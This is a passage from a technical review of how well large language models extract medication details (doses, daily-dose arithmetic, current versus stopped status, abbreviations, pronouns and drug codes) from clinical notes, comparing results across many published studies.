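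Doctors often left out units, and the annotators filled in the unit that a pharmacist would understand. ChatGPT supplied only 38% of them. If the model had been told to leave out anything the note does not state, a blank would have been correct. A blank is also safer than a guess, since reading levothyroxine 50 as milligrams instead of micrograms would multiply the dose by a thousand.

In a second task, ChatGPT rewrote the lines in full, and two experts judged whether the meaning was preserved. Without examples, it expanded "opc", which means by mouth after meals, to "oral, by consumption". The one invented instruction that Isaradech and colleagues describe from the test set came from the prompt with examples, although in the abstract they credit few-shot prompting with preventing hallucinations. The original line prescribed half a tablet of the antipsychotic risperidone at bedtime, and ChatGPT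 added "0.25 Tablet oral as needed for agitation". One case in 50 is compatible with a true rate from under 0.1% to about 11%, so the study cannot show that examples prevent hallucinations.

In the journal version, Isaradech, Riedel and colleagues (2025) ran the same prompts on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and Google's medical model MedLM. Most of these models beat ChatGPT 3.5, even though the team had tuned the prompts for the older model. *Feasibility of Using Large Language Models for Structured Medication Extraction* (Schulte, Abusharkh and colleagues, 2026) and *Scalable Medication Extraction and Discontinuation Identification from Electronic Health Records* (Shao and colleagues, 2025) also examine prompting with and without examples. Shao and colleagues found that examples improved the results further.

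### Letters and clinic records

Doctors' letters often describe several drugs at once, so linking each attribute to the right drug matters here too. In *Medication information extraction using local large language models*, Richter-Pechanski, Seiferling and colleagues (2025) had open-weight models find drugs and link their attributes in one pass. They used the English n2c2 2018 summaries and CARDIO:DE, a set of German cardiology letters. *A distributable German clinical corpus containing cardiovascular clinical routine doctor’s letters* describes CARDIO:DE and its separate training and test parts.

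The study's best results came from fine-tuned Llama models, not zero-shot prompts. On the English summaries, the fine-tuned models beat the previous best systems by up to 6 percentage points of F1 on reasons for medication and up to 10 on adverse drug events. On the German letters, they beat older methods by up to 16 points overall. The improvement on reasons suggests that earlier systems had not reached the limit set by disagreement between annotators. OpenBioLLM, a biomedical model, frequently broke the required format and made things up, so specialising a model in medicine does not guarantee better extraction.

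The largest test without worked examples used 10,369 prescription records for opioid use disorder, covering 776 patients at five rural US clinics (Fei, Turali and colleagues, 2025, *Customizing Open-Source LLMs for Quantitative Medication Attribute Extraction across Heterogeneous EHR Systems*). Medical professionals had labelled every record. Each clinic stored its data differently, with some facts in database fields and others in free-text directions. The models had to produce the date, drug, duration, total quantity, daily quantity and refills in a fixed schema.

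The prompts contained rules instead of examples. One rule was to add up separate doses, so that one tablet in the morning and half at night became 1.5 tablets a day. Each clinic's format also had its own prompt, which listed which field held which fact. Fei and colleagues describe the system as free of site-specific engineering, which seems overstated, although writing such a list is much less work than labelling records.

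They report two figures. Coverage is the share of records for which the model gave a readable answer that software could match to the right prescription. Accuracy is the share of those covered records in which every scored value was right. Multiplying the two gives the share of all records that came out fully correct:

| Model | Coverage | Accuracy when covered | Fully correct, of all records |
|---|---|---|---|
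| Qwen2.5 32B | 93.4% | 93.0% | 87% |
| MedGemma 27B | 93.1% | 92.2% | 86% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.0% | 91.1% | 70% |
| Qwen3 4B | 54.0% | 91.0% | 49% |

All four models look equally good on accuracy alone, but the smallest got only half the records right because so many of its answers were missing or unmatched. Results also varied by clinic. Qwen2.5 covered about 96% of the records at the two largest clinics but 52% at another, so an average over several sites is a poor predictor of how a model will do at a new one.

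At the largest clinic, about a fifth of the records lacked key entries. Fei and colleagues replaced missing daily quantities with the usual value for that drug, and missing totals with the median. That may be reasonable for studying treatment patterns across thousands of patients, but it gives individual patients values that are not in their records. Fei and colleagues do not make clear how much these filled-in values contributed to the scores, which further complicates the headline figures.

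### Working out a daily dose

Researchers often want a number that the text never states, such as how many milligrams a patient takes per day or how many days a prescription lasts. The model, or the software behind it, then has to do arithmetic with the extracted values. Fei and colleagues calculated the days of treatment that each prescription covered:

$$\text{days covered}=(\text{refills}+1)\times\begin{cases}\text{duration}, & \text{if stated}\\[4pt] \dfrac{\text{total quantity}}{\text{daily quantity}}, & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

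One of their sample records is for 84 tablets, one every 8 hours for up to 28 days. Three tablets a day for 28 days makes 84, so the quantity, frequency and duration are consistent. A system can run this check without labelled data. But if the record had no duration and the model misread "every 8 hours" as "every 12 hours", dividing 84 tablets by two a day would give 42 days of treatment, two weeks too long.

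Injections caused bigger problems, because the models often failed to convert their schedules into durations, and the team set those durations by hand. Another sample record is for Vivitrol, an injection given every four weeks, with a quantity of one and two refills. The prescription covers 84 days, but a model that treats the single injection as a daily dose gets 3 days. The team also found cases in which a model had read a weight, such as "250 g", as 250 tablets a day.

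Garcia-Agundez, Kay and colleagues (2024), in *Structuring medication signeturs as a language regression task*, tested the arithmetic itself. (A signetur, or sig, is the line of directions on a prescription.) They asked GPT-4 for the average daily dose in 702 sigs for hydroxychloroquine and 22,104 for prednisone, two drugs with often complicated directions. One patient, for example, was to take one tablet on five days of the week and two on Mondays and Fridays. With 200 mg tablets, the average is

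$$\frac{5\times 200+2\times 400}{7}\approx 257\ \text{mg per day}.$$

GPT-4 came within 0.1 mg of the correct daily dose for 76.9% of the hydroxychloroquine prescription instructions with no examples in the prompt, and for 94.0% with 100 labelled examples. The average error fell from 32.5 to 4.3 mg a day, compared with an average dose of 298 mg.

For prednisone, adding examples to the prompt raised the share of results with an error within 0.1% of the average dose from 81.8% to 93.0%. Some of the zero-shot misses may have been due to rounding, because the prompt specified one decimal place and 0.1% of the average dose is only 0.009 mg. With a tolerance of 10%, the share was 89.9% zero-shot and 94.8% with examples.

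The examples probably helped partly by supplying local knowledge. Some sigs contain two conflicting instructions because the doctor typed a new dose without deleting the default text. A review of patient charts showed that the second instruction was the right one, and the annotators followed that rule, but the prompt did not mention it. A hospital that knows about this habit could include the rule in a zero-shot prompt, which might narrow the gap. The prompt also allowed only a bare number as the answer, so GPT-4 could not write out its working, whereas Fei and colleagues' schema included a field for it.

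Two more rheumatologists reviewed the 36 hydroxychloroquine prescription directions (sigs) on which GPT-4 still disagreed with the labels. They confirmed 24 and 20, respectively, as model errors and marked 14 and 13 as ambiguous. Even a perfect reader could not have matched every label, because some directions, such as "as directed", contain no dose.

Ordinary code does well on the simpler cases. In *Approaches for extracting daily dosage from free-text prescription signatures in heart failure*, Haaker, Choi and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o, with a few-shot prompt, to RxSig, a free program built from hand-written text patterns. They used 29,835 prescription signatures from the University of Utah's health system and kept 30% for testing. They counted an answer as correct only if the dose and any duration both matched.

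| | GPT-4o | RxSig |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 7,051 | 6,845 |
| Incorrect | 179 | 71 |
| F1 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Time for the test set | 210 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Cost | $25 | none |

RxSig found fewer doses than GPT-4o but made fewer than half as many mistakes. It marks a result as uncertain if any number in the directions doesn't match its patterns, and Haaker and colleagues counted these results as unanswered. GPT-4o nearly always answered. Given "take 1/2 tablet (50 mg) by mouth every day", it returned 25 mg, apparently because it took 50 mg as the strength of a whole tablet and halved it. An obvious design would use rules for the directions they fully recognise and send only the rest to a model.

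### What the scores add up to

Recent models still extract doses poorly from some kinds of text. *Knowledge-augmented Agentic AI for Mental Health Medication Information Seeking* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models from 2024 and 2025 on patients' online posts about psychiatric drugs, with physicians' labels as the reference standard. F1 scores ranged from 0.89 to 0.97 for drug names, but only from 0.52 to 0.75 for doses. The newer GPT-5-mini did worse than GPT-4.1-mini on both. Patients describe doses more loosely than doctors do, so these figures may understate performance on clinical notes.

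The table puts the main results together, with the year in which each model came out.

| Attribute | Model | Prompting | Result | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug name | GPT-3 (2022) | zero-shot | recall 0.87, precision 0.83 | Agrawal and colleagues |
| Drug name | ChatGPT 3.5 (2022) | ten examples | F1 0.99, partial match | Isaradech and colleagues |
| Drug name | nine models (2024–25) | one prompt for all fields | F1 0.89–0.97 | Yu and colleagues |
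| Dose | GPT-3 (2022) | one example | linked F1 0.80 | Agrawal and colleagues |
| Strength | ChatGPT 3.5 (2022) | ten examples | F1 0.99, partial match | Isaradech and colleagues |
| Dose | nine models (2024–25) | one prompt for all fields | F1 0.52–0.75 | Yu and colleagues |
| Route | GPT-3 (2022) | one example | linked F1 0.63 | Agrawal and colleagues |
| Route | ChatGPT 3.5 (2022) | ten examples | F1 1.00, partial match | Isaradech and colleagues |
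| Frequency | GPT-3 (2022) | one example | linked F1 0.60 | Agrawal and colleagues |
| Reason | GPT-3 (2022) | one example | linked F1 0.34 | Agrawal and colleagues |
| Duration | GPT-3 (2022) | one example | linked F1 0.16 | Agrawal and colleagues |
| Whole prescription | Qwen2.5 32B (2024) | rules, no examples | 87% fully correct | Fei and colleagues |
| Daily dose, hydroxychloroquine | GPT-4 (2023) | zero-shot | 76.9% correct | Garcia-Agundez and colleagues |
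| Daily dose, hydroxychloroquine | GPT-4 (2023) | 100 examples | 94.0% correct | Garcia-Agundez and colleagues |
| Daily dose, heart failure drugs | GPT-4o (2024) | few-shot | F1 0.98 | Haaker and colleagues |

The scores cannot be ranked directly across rows. A dose score of 0.80 on narrative text, where a number could belong to any of several drugs, may be a better performance than 0.99 on lines with one drug each. The last three rows are not directly comparable either. The 702 hydroxychloroquine sigs represent about 12,250 orders, so a common direction counts once however often doctors used it. The heart failure set has only 5,633 distinct sigs among 29,835, so common, easy directions count many times. Many of the test directions must also have appeared in the data that Haaker and colleagues used to refine the prompt.

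Studies define a dose differently. *Curation and Extraction of Drug-Related Entities from Reddit Platform* (2026) labels the dose in "2 mg" as "2", while Agrawal and colleagues include the unit. The models in the Reddit study returned only part of a dose, or split it in two, so often that the researchers excluded doses from the models' scores.

Models extract drug names most reliably, but their precision of 0.83 in the one clear zero-shot test is too low to use the results unchecked. Strength and route are also reliable when a short prescription states them explicitly. Frequency is probably reliable in such prescriptions too, despite its linked score of 0.60 in 2022, because a correct daily dose depends on it and GPT-4o got the daily dose right for almost all the heart failure sigs. Directions with changing doses, long gaps between doses or missing units still need checking.

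How reliably models extract duration depends on the kind of text. "For 28 days" in a prescription is easy to copy, but durations in narrative notes had the worst results of any field in 2022. Models still extract the reasons for prescribing unreliably. The attribute scores above all come from models released before 2026. The nearest evidence on newer models is *MedicalBench* (2026), which tests zero-shot whether a model can tell if a long note documents a given medical concept, including diseases that the note only implies. Working out why a doctor chose a drug often takes the same kind of inference. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 scored highest, with an F1 of 0.62, compared with 0.47 for the older GPT-4.1.

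## Telling current medications from stopped ones

A model can find a drug's name by copying a word from the note, but the drug's status depends on the words around the name and sometimes on facts that are not in the note. "Lisinopril d/c'd 2/2 cough", from the invented note, is an easy case because "d/c'd" (discontinued) directly follows the name. But in "d/c'd on lisinopril", the same abbreviation means that the hospital discharged the patient, who still takes the drug.

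### What a status depends on

*Extracting Medication Changes in Clinical Narratives using Pre-trained Language Models* (Ramachandran, Lybarger and colleagues, 2022) uses CMED, a set of 500 notes in which annotators labelled 9,013 drug mentions. For each mention, the annotators recorded whether the note discusses a change to the drug. If it does, they also recorded details that a one-word status column can't record separately: the kind of change, who made it, when it happens, how certain it is and whether the note negates it.

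Much of the difficulty is that a medication's status changes over time. In CMED, the antibiotic in "Treat with Keflex 500 qid x 7 days" has two events, a start now and a stop in the future. Similarly, the doxycycline in the invented note is active on the day of the visit, but a researcher reading the table two months later should not assume the patient still takes it.

Plans and negations are less common. Of the 1,413 changes in CMED's training notes, 234 were conditional or hypothetical. Only 32 were negated, which was too few for Ramachandran and colleagues to train a classifier on. Patients made 107 of the changes themselves. In *Extracting and Classifying Drug Discontinuations From Estonian Electronic Health Records*, Šuvalov, Umov and colleagues (2026) also address whether patients made the change themselves.

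About 78% of the drug mentions share a sentence with at least one other drug, and in roughly 36% of sentences with several drugs, the drugs don't all have the same label. In one CMED sentence, the doctor plans to start a beta blocker if the patient's heart turns out to pump poorly, and mentions aldactone only as a possibility. A model that gives every drug in the sentence the same status would get at least one of them wrong.

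### Held, switched and proposed drugs

These three invented sentences show how much a medication's status depends on the labelling rules. The statuses follow the rules that Agrawal and colleagues wrote for their CASI snippets.

| Text | Correct status | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| "Warfarin held for colonoscopy, resume Friday." | warfarin: discontinued | active |
| "Switched from sertraline to venlafaxine." | sertraline: discontinued; venlafaxine: active | the two reversed, or both active |
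| "BP still high. Consider adding amlodipine." | amlodipine: neither | active |

A model that calls the warfarin active may have understood the sentence, since the patient will take it again on Friday. Excluding paused drugs from the active list is a convention. *Serialisation Strategy Matters* (2026), which tests models on structured medication records, also excludes "on-hold" drugs in a prompt. A zero-shot prompt can state the convention in one line. For clinical use, a separate "on hold" status would be better, because a doctor needs to know that someone must restart the warfarin.

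In the second sentence, one verb gives two drugs opposite statuses, so a model that gets the direction wrong makes two errors. People can't always tell the direction either. Agrawal and colleagues explain their resolver with the phrase "Switched Advil for Tylenol", which could mean that the patient now takes Tylenol or that the patient now takes Advil.

Proposed drugs are the hardest category to define. Agrawal and colleagues label them "neither", but they label Citrucel active where the doctor has "recommended" it, and Inderal LA active where the doctor writes "I will also start her on Inderal LA". They seem to draw the line somewhere between considering a drug and recommending it. Their prompt gave GPT-3 the three status names without defining them, so some of the model's errors may have been reasonable readings of an unclear instruction.

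### GPT-3's results on status

With a zero-shot prompt, GPT-3 had a conditional accuracy of 0.85 and a macro F1 of 0.69. "Conditional" means that Agrawal and colleagues scored status only for the 241 of 340 drugs that every version of their GPT-3 system had found. This allowed a fair comparison between prompts, but it left out 29% of the drugs, which may have been harder to classify as well as harder to find.

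GPT-3 found 87% of the drugs. If it got the status right for 85% of those, about 74% of all the drugs would appear in the table with the correct status. This is a rough estimate, and the true figure is probably lower if the excluded drugs were harder.

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the three statuses:

$$\text{macro }F_1=\frac{F_1(\text{active})+F_1(\text{discontinued})+F_1(\text{neither})}{3}$$

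Macro F1 gives a rare status as much weight as a common one. Suppose that of 100 drugs, 60 are active, 32 are discontinued and 8 are neither, and a model labels them all correctly except the last 8, which it labels active. Its accuracy is 92%, but its F1 score is 0.94 for active, 1.00 for discontinued and 0 for neither, so its macro F1, the mean of the three, is 0.65.

Something like this happened when Agrawal and colleagues added a worked example to the prompt:

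| Method | Conditional accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| One example | 0.89 | 0.62 |
| One example showing all three statuses | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| One example with the statuses shuffled | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| T-Few, fine-tuned on 20 labelled snippets | 0.86 | 0.57 |

With one example in the prompt, accuracy rose but macro F1 fell. If the example had no drug marked "neither", GPT-3 rarely used that status, even though the instruction named it. This is probably because a language model continues the pattern in its prompt, so when every bracket in the example contains "active" or "discontinued", a third word becomes less likely.

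Showing all three statuses in the example solved most of the problem, and seemed to matter more than assigning them to the right drugs. The macro F1 scores varied by 0.03 or 0.04 depending on the example, so the gap between 0.71 and 0.66 may be partly noise. Either way, a hospital with no labelled notes could invent an example that includes every status.

Including an example in the prompt can also unexpectedly cause errors. In one snippet, a doctor stops the painkiller Dilaudid, keeps the patient on Kadian and writes "would continue Levaquin". GPT-3 classified all three drugs correctly without an example. When given a correctly labelled example that contained no discontinued drugs, it marked all three as discontinued, the opposite of the usual tendency to avoid a status absent from the example.

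### Twelve models on three datasets

Shao and colleagues tested later models on a larger scale. Using notes from three sources, they compared 12 models on finding drugs, classifying each drug's status, and doing both in sequence. They focused mainly on discontinuation, because a doctor who misses it may restart a drug that has already failed or harmed the patient.

GPT-4o had the highest average F1 on all three tasks without any examples:

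| Task | Average F1, GPT-4o zero-shot |
|---|---|
| Finding the drugs | 94.0% |
| Classifying discontinuation | 78.1% |
| Both together | 72.7% |

Most of the loss in the combined score comes from errors in labelling medication status. If GPT-4o had found every drug, the combined score would probably have stayed near 78%, whereas perfect status labels would have raised it to about 94%. Multiplying the scores for finding drugs and labelling their status gives 73.4%, close to the combined result. F1 scores do not strictly multiply, but the match suggests that the errors simply accumulate over the two steps.

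Open-weight models came close to GPT-4o and sometimes beat it. Llama 3.1 70B had the best combined score on two of the datasets, with 76.2% on Re-CASI and 60.2% on MIV-Med, and the best status score on MIV-Med, at 68.7%. A hospital that cannot send notes to an outside company therefore loses little accuracy by using a local model of this size. The source of the notes made a bigger difference, since the best combined score on MIV-Med was 16 points below the best on Re-CASI.

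Models specialised in medicine did worse than the leading general ones. One possible reason is that knowing what a drug does helps little in working out whether "held" applies to that drug or the one before it, though Shao and colleagues' result does not establish the cause. Worked examples generally raised the scores. Asking the models to reason step by step gave inconsistent gains, so a hospital should not assume that a longer answer is more accurate.

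### What one note cannot settle

Suppose a cardiologist stops a patient's metoprolol on Monday, and on Wednesday another doctor writes a note that still lists it. A model that reads Wednesday's note perfectly will report metoprolol as active. The error is in the note, and correcting it requires Monday's note or asking the patient.

The obvious check is the hospital's structured medication history, the database of prescriptions and other drug records. Jiang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Treatment-Context Medication Evidence Across Clinic Notes and Structured EHR Medication History*, compared the two sources at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. They took 27,552 drug mentions from clinic notes and looked for each one in the patient's structured history, with progressively looser rules for a match:

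| What counts as a match | Share of note mentions matched |
|---|---|
| Same drug label, same visit | 16.7% |
| Same ingredient or broad drug category also allowed, same visit | 54.9% |
| The same rules, within 30 days before or after the note | 90.2% |
| The same rules, anywhere in the patient's history | 95.9% |

The 90.2% is weak evidence about whether a medication is current or stopped. Almost all of the rise from 16.7% to 54.9% comes from category matches, which can link different drugs. If a doctor replaces metoprolol with carvedilol, another beta blocker, and the database still lists metoprolol, the new drug could count as a match for the old one. The 30-day window causes a similar problem, because a prescription from three weeks before the note may be for a drug the doctor has just stopped.

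A failed match is just as hard to interpret. Jiang and colleagues had records of checks on 100 drug mentions that had no match under a stricter comparison. In 80, the software had failed to map the drug's name to a standard one. Only 7 looked like facts that appeared in the notes alone, and 6 looked like gaps in the structured history. The sample predates corrections to the data, so these proportions are only a rough guide.

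In the same study, the system identified drugs much more reliably than changes to them. In a random audit of 1,000 mentions, 582 were clear enough to judge. Among these, the drug label agreed with the audit in 92.1% of cases, but the action label, such as start, stop or hold, agreed in only 53.3%. The audit did not directly test how well a prompted model reads medication status. Qwen2.5 32B had proposed the drug names, and the action labels were a secondary part of the system. It is also unclear whether independent human reviewers made the audit decisions.

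### Combining notes over time

Reading many notes, and treating each as evidence of medication use on one day, can help overcome the limits of a single note. *Auditable LLM Curation of Clinical Notes Refines GLP-1 Initiation, Persistence Ascertainment* (2026) describes a system that does this for semaglutide and tirzepatide, two drugs for diabetes and obesity. An open-weight OpenAI model, GPT-OSS-20B, classified each passage as showing that the patient was taking the drug, was not taking it or had never started.

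The system did not accept automatically filled medication lists as proof of use, because a drug can stay on a list after the patient has stopped it. Two physicians reviewed 221 passages of ordinary prose and found that the model had identified the medication's status correctly 88.2% of the time. That is a good result, but the task was narrower than most in this field because the system followed only two drugs. The researchers also sampled from passages the model had already extracted, so statements it missed could not lower the score.

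Fixed rules then combined the passages into a treatment history. The rules counted a patient as having stopped the drug if a note recorded that they were not taking it, unless another note within the next 60 days showed them taking it again. They counted a patient as still on the drug only if a note from the previous 180 days confirmed it. At one site, 42.3% of semaglutide patients were still on treatment after 18 months according to these rules, compared with 55.4% according to the same patients' prescription records. For tirzepatide, the figures were 43.1% and 58.3%.

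Prescription records probably overstate use, because patients do not always take what a doctor prescribes. But some of the difference must come from the rules, which allowed gaps of different lengths before treatment counted as over. Notes also often fail to record whether a patient started a drug. Only 37.5% of the patients with a semaglutide prescription had a note confirming that they had started within three months of it, and the researchers rightly did not treat the others as non-users.

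Timelines need accurate dates as well as accurate statuses. *CliniCIRCA* (2026), a system that uses language models to build histories of mental health patients, made errors in both exact and approximate dates. Human reviewers found at least one timing error in 50 of 52 processed notes. In 151 cases, the system gave a drug from before the hospital stay a time tag tied to the admission, which could make an old prescription look like a new one.

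### Has the gap narrowed?

Models have become better at extracting drug names and at identifying medication status, but the published results do not show the gap between the two narrowing. GPT-3's zero-shot precision and recall for drug names give an F1 of 0.85, which is 16 points above its macro F1 for status. GPT-4o scored 94.0% for drug names and 78.1% for status, also a gap of about 16 points. The studies used different notes and may have averaged their status scores differently, so the similarity of the gaps is partly a coincidence.

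Training on labelled notes does not reliably close the gap between finding drugs and classifying changes to them either. On CMED, Ramachandran and colleagues' fine-tuned models reached an F1 of 0.96 for finding drugs and 0.83 for classifying changes when given the correct drug names. *Contextualized Medication Information Extraction Using Transformer-based Deep Learning Architectures* (2023) reports better results with GatorTron, a family of models trained on more than 90 billion words: 0.98 for finding drugs, about 0.94 for deciding whether a note discusses a change and about 0.91 for the details of the change. These scores are closer together, but about 73% of the drug mentions in CMED's training notes involve no change, so a program could do fairly well on the second task by always answering "no change".

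An Oxford study, *Integrating Natural Language Processing in Child and Adolescent Mental Health Services Research* (Chen, Chapman and colleagues, 2026), found a much wider gap. The researchers trained a model on 549 labelled notes and tested it on 148 others. Its F1 was 0.98 for drug names, 0.92 for doses and 0.91 for frequencies, but only 0.66 for medication actions. Exact matching probably accounts for some of the difference. The annotators also agreed less on actions than on any other medication label.

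These 2026 studies used small or older models, so they may understate how well the year's best models handle a sentence like "Switched from sertraline to venlafaxine". I expect the best models to make fewer mistakes with such sentences.

Even a model that reads clinical notes more accurately cannot determine whether a held drug counts as discontinued, because the schema has to define that. It also cannot identify a change missing from the notes, such as another doctor stopping the patient's metoprolol on Monday.

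## Resolving abbreviations, pronouns and drug codes

Entity resolution means working out what each word in a note refers to: the sense of an abbreviation, the phrase a pronoun stands for, or the standard code for a drug or disease. Without it, a table can list every drug with the right status and still be hard to use, because the entries keep the note's wording. "PCN" may appear in one row and "penicillin" in another, and a third row may contain a drug that the patient's mother took.

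### Abbreviations

Here are two invented lines from different notes:

> Started atorvastatin 40 mg daily for HLD.
>
> HLD 100 mg IM q4 weeks, last dose Monday.

*No BLT*, an article on acronyms in medical records, lists seven meanings for HLD. In the first line it stands for hyperlipidaemia (high blood fats), the reason for the statin. In the second it stands for haloperidol decanoate, an antipsychotic injected every few weeks. A model that reads both as hyperlipidaemia leaves an antipsychotic out of the table. Misreading abbreviations had also led 9% to 12% of physicians in Malaysia to make a wrong diagnosis and give the wrong therapy, according to *Deciphering Abbreviations in Malaysian Clinical Notes Using Machine Learning*.

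Agrawal and colleagues tested GPT-3 on 18,164 CASI snippets covering 41 acronyms. Each prompt contained a snippet and an instruction to expand a named abbreviation, but not the list of possible meanings. Given "LUNGS: CTA", for example, GPT-3 correctly wrote "Clear to auscultation". A resolver then compared GPT-3's answer with the list and chose the meaning that shared the longest run of characters with it, so "right atria" counted as "right atrium".

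| Method | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| Always the commonest meaning | 0.79 | 0.28 |
| Latent Meaning Cells, an older model trained on MIMIC notes | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| GPT-3, zero-shot | 0.86 | 0.69 |

GPT-3 is only a little more accurate than a program that ignores the note and always gives the most common meaning. The difference is much bigger in macro F1, which gives each meaning equal weight. For an acronym whose three meanings occur in 79, 15 and 6 of 100 snippets, always choosing the most common gives an F1 of 0.88 for that meaning and zero for the other two. The average is 0.29, close to the 0.28 in the table. GPT-3's 0.69 means that it often recognised the rarer meanings, which a busy human reader is most likely to miss, though much less reliably than the common ones. If its F1 on the most common of the three meanings were 0.92, the other two would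 average about 0.58.

CASI was public before OpenAI trained GPT-3, so the model might have memorised some of the answers. To check, Agrawal and colleagues labelled 50 acronyms in CASI that the original annotators had left unlabelled. GPT-3 expanded 47 correctly, including two with typing errors, such as "SMIV" for the ventilator setting SIMV, so it could expand abbreviations without having seen the labels. But Agrawal and colleagues concede that these acronyms were easier, since many may have only one clinical meaning. The check is therefore weak evidence about rare meanings, where memorised labels would have helped most.

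Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025), in *Diagnosing our datasets*, searched for ten CASI sentences in two open collections of training text and found none. The search can't show whether commercial models were trained on CASI sentences, because their training text is not public, and they left Anthropic's Claude out of their CASI test for this reason. They also point out that a snippet can contain the full form of the abbreviation being tested. For example, one may mention an "enterocutaneous fistula" and later call it an "EC fistula".

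They therefore built MedLingo, a set of 100 pieces of jargon from MIMIC-IV notes, each in a short question with almost no context. With one worked example in the prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, got 96% right and the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B got 83%. On a version of CASI rebalanced so that rare meanings counted for more, Llama scored 76%. This doesn't show that Llama is worse than GPT-3, which scored 86%, because rebalancing removes most of the benefit of guessing the most common meaning.

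Jia and colleagues found that models did better on abbreviations that appear more often, with the right meaning, in online text. How often doctors use an abbreviation correlated only weakly (0.15) with how often it appears online. For example, "AVSS" (afebrile, vital signs stable) occurs 10,766 times in MIMIC-IV discharge notes, but only about 12 documents in an open 4.5-terabyte training collection use it in that sense. Every model except Claude got it wrong. A hospital can probably fix many such errors by including its own list of abbreviations in the prompt.

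Smaller models need more help expanding acronyms. *PLACID* (Aithal, Kotz and Mitchell, 2026) tested models of 2 to 10 billion parameters on a single Apple computer. General models spotted acronyms with about 99% accuracy but expanded only about 66% of them correctly. Passing the acronyms to a medically trained model raised this to about 81%. However, the paper reports that the correct meaning was the most common one for that acronym in at least 90% of the examples, so a lookup table built from the test set would have beaten the system, though a hospital wouldn't have such a table for its own notes. The text also came from abstracts of research papers, which are much tidier than clinical notes.

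Common English abbreviations are close to solved for large models. *ACE-ICD* (2025) describes prompted models as comparable to supervised ones on CASI, even without examples. But a review by Kugic (2024) found too few studies of single-letter abbreviations and of languages other than English.

### Pronouns

Suppose a note says, "Mother had breast cancer. She took tamoxifen for five years." If the model takes "she" to mean the patient, it will wrongly add tamoxifen to the patient's medication history.

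Agrawal and colleagues tested coreference resolution, the skill of matching a pronoun to the phrase it stands for, on 100 pairs chosen to be difficult. For instance, they left out "he" and "she" unless the snippet had already mentioned someone other than the patient.

| Method | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Older program, trained on non-clinical text | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| GPT-3, zero-shot | 0.78 | 0.58 |
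| GPT-3, one correct example | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| GPT-3, one wrong example | 0.76 | 0.78 |

These scores count matching words, so a recall of 0.78 does not mean that GPT-3 resolved 78% of the pronouns correctly. In the snippet "Did develop some tremors, however. These were well managed.", the correct answer for "These" is "some tremors". An answer of "did develop some tremors" resolves the pronoun correctly and has a recall of 1.0, but its precision is 0.5 because only two of its four words are in the label.

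This explains why a wrong example worked as well as a right one. In one of the wrong examples, a doctor is worried about a patient's raised CEA, a tumour marker, and plans to "keep watching that". "That" refers to the CEA, but the prompt gave the answer as "progression of disease". The example still showed GPT-3 the format, so the model stopped adding words and precision rose. Recall did not improve, which suggests that the model learned nothing from the examples about which phrase to choose.

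Jia and colleagues' prompt may contain an accidental case of this. Claude scored 96% even though the prompt's worked example, as printed in their paper, expands "creat" to "creatine". In a clinical note, "creat" almost always means creatinine, a different substance.

A hospital with no labelled notes can therefore write its own example for this task without worrying much about whether the example's answer is right. It should be more careful with medication status, because leaving one of the statuses out of the example changed the model's answers.

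GPT-3 without an example was barely better than the older program, and the scores Sivarajkumar and colleagues later reported varied widely with the prompt and the model. Today's models probably do better, but scores from 2022 to 2024 can't show whether they have solved the problem. An average over all pronouns also hides the most serious errors, since confusing a patient with a relative is worse than quoting a few words too many.

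### Four coding systems

Codes let researchers count "Glucophage", "metformin HCl" and "metformin 500" as the same drug. Four systems come up most often, and the metformin entry in the invented note ("Cont metformin 500 mg PO daily for T2DM") shows how they differ:

| System | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| RxNorm, from the US National Library of Medicine | drug names, by ingredient, strength and form | metformin: 6809 |
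| ATC, from the World Health Organization | drugs, grouped by the organ they act on and their use | metformin: A10BA02 |
| SNOMED CT | most things in a record, including symptoms, diseases and procedures | type 2 diabetes: 44054006 |
| ICD-10-CM, the US version of ICD-10 | diagnoses, for billing and statistics | type 2 diabetes without complications: E11.9 |

ATC codes have five levels, each more specific than the last. "A" is the digestive system and metabolism, "A10" is drugs for diabetes, and the full code identifies metformin. ICD-10-CM codes also become more specific as they get longer. The digits of a SNOMED CT or RxNorm number do not encode its meaning, so a model cannot work out the number from the disease or drug and must either have memorized it or look it up.

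### Drug names and classes

Giving drugs their standard names is the easiest part of coding. *EHRmonize* (Matos, Gallifant and colleagues, 2024) tested how well five models standardised 398 common medication entries from two hospital databases. With ten examples in the prompt, GPT-4o got 97% of the routes and 82% of the generic drug names right. The entries were short strings from database fields, such as "normal saline" with the route "IV", so the model didn't have to find them in a note. It gave RxNorm names, not code numbers.

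Routes were easy partly because the sample had only five or six different correct answers per database, compared with 50 or more for drug names. Some naming errors may also be a matter of convention. The rules dropped the salt from "hydromorphone hydrochloride" but kept it in "metoprolol tartrate", and they turned "dextrose 50%" into "glucose 500 mg/ml". A clinician would accept several other versions. Accuracy also varied by source. The physician who reviewed GPT-4o's output corrected 10 of 100 names from MIMIC-IV and 22 of 100 from the other database.

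*AI-Powered Drug Classification and Indication Mapping for Pharmacoepidemiologic Studies* (Ogorek, 2025) tested how well GPT-4o assigns ATC codes to drugs. The inputs were drug names with daily doses from a company's automatic pill dispensers, such as "pms-quetiapine|2 pills of 200 mg, 4 pills of 25 mg". GPT-4o had to give only the second level of the code, and its prompt included four worked examples. Of 200 answers, 175 were perfect, 10 had a minor problem and 15 had a major one, so 92.5% were at least mostly correct, with a 95% margin of error of about four percentage points.

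Some drugs have more than one ATC code, and the right one can depend on the dose. Low-dose aspirin prevents clots (B01) and high-dose aspirin relieves pain (N02). When the prompt asked for codes alone, GPT-4o gave B01 as its first choice for every dose, even three grams a day. When it had to explain its reasoning first, it chose correctly.

Some of the serious errors would be hard to spot in a finished table. GPT-4o classified Statex, a Canadian brand of morphine, as a statin, apparently because of the name. It also classified methotrexate as a cancer drug instead of an immunosuppressant, partly because the input presented what is often a weekly dose as a daily one.

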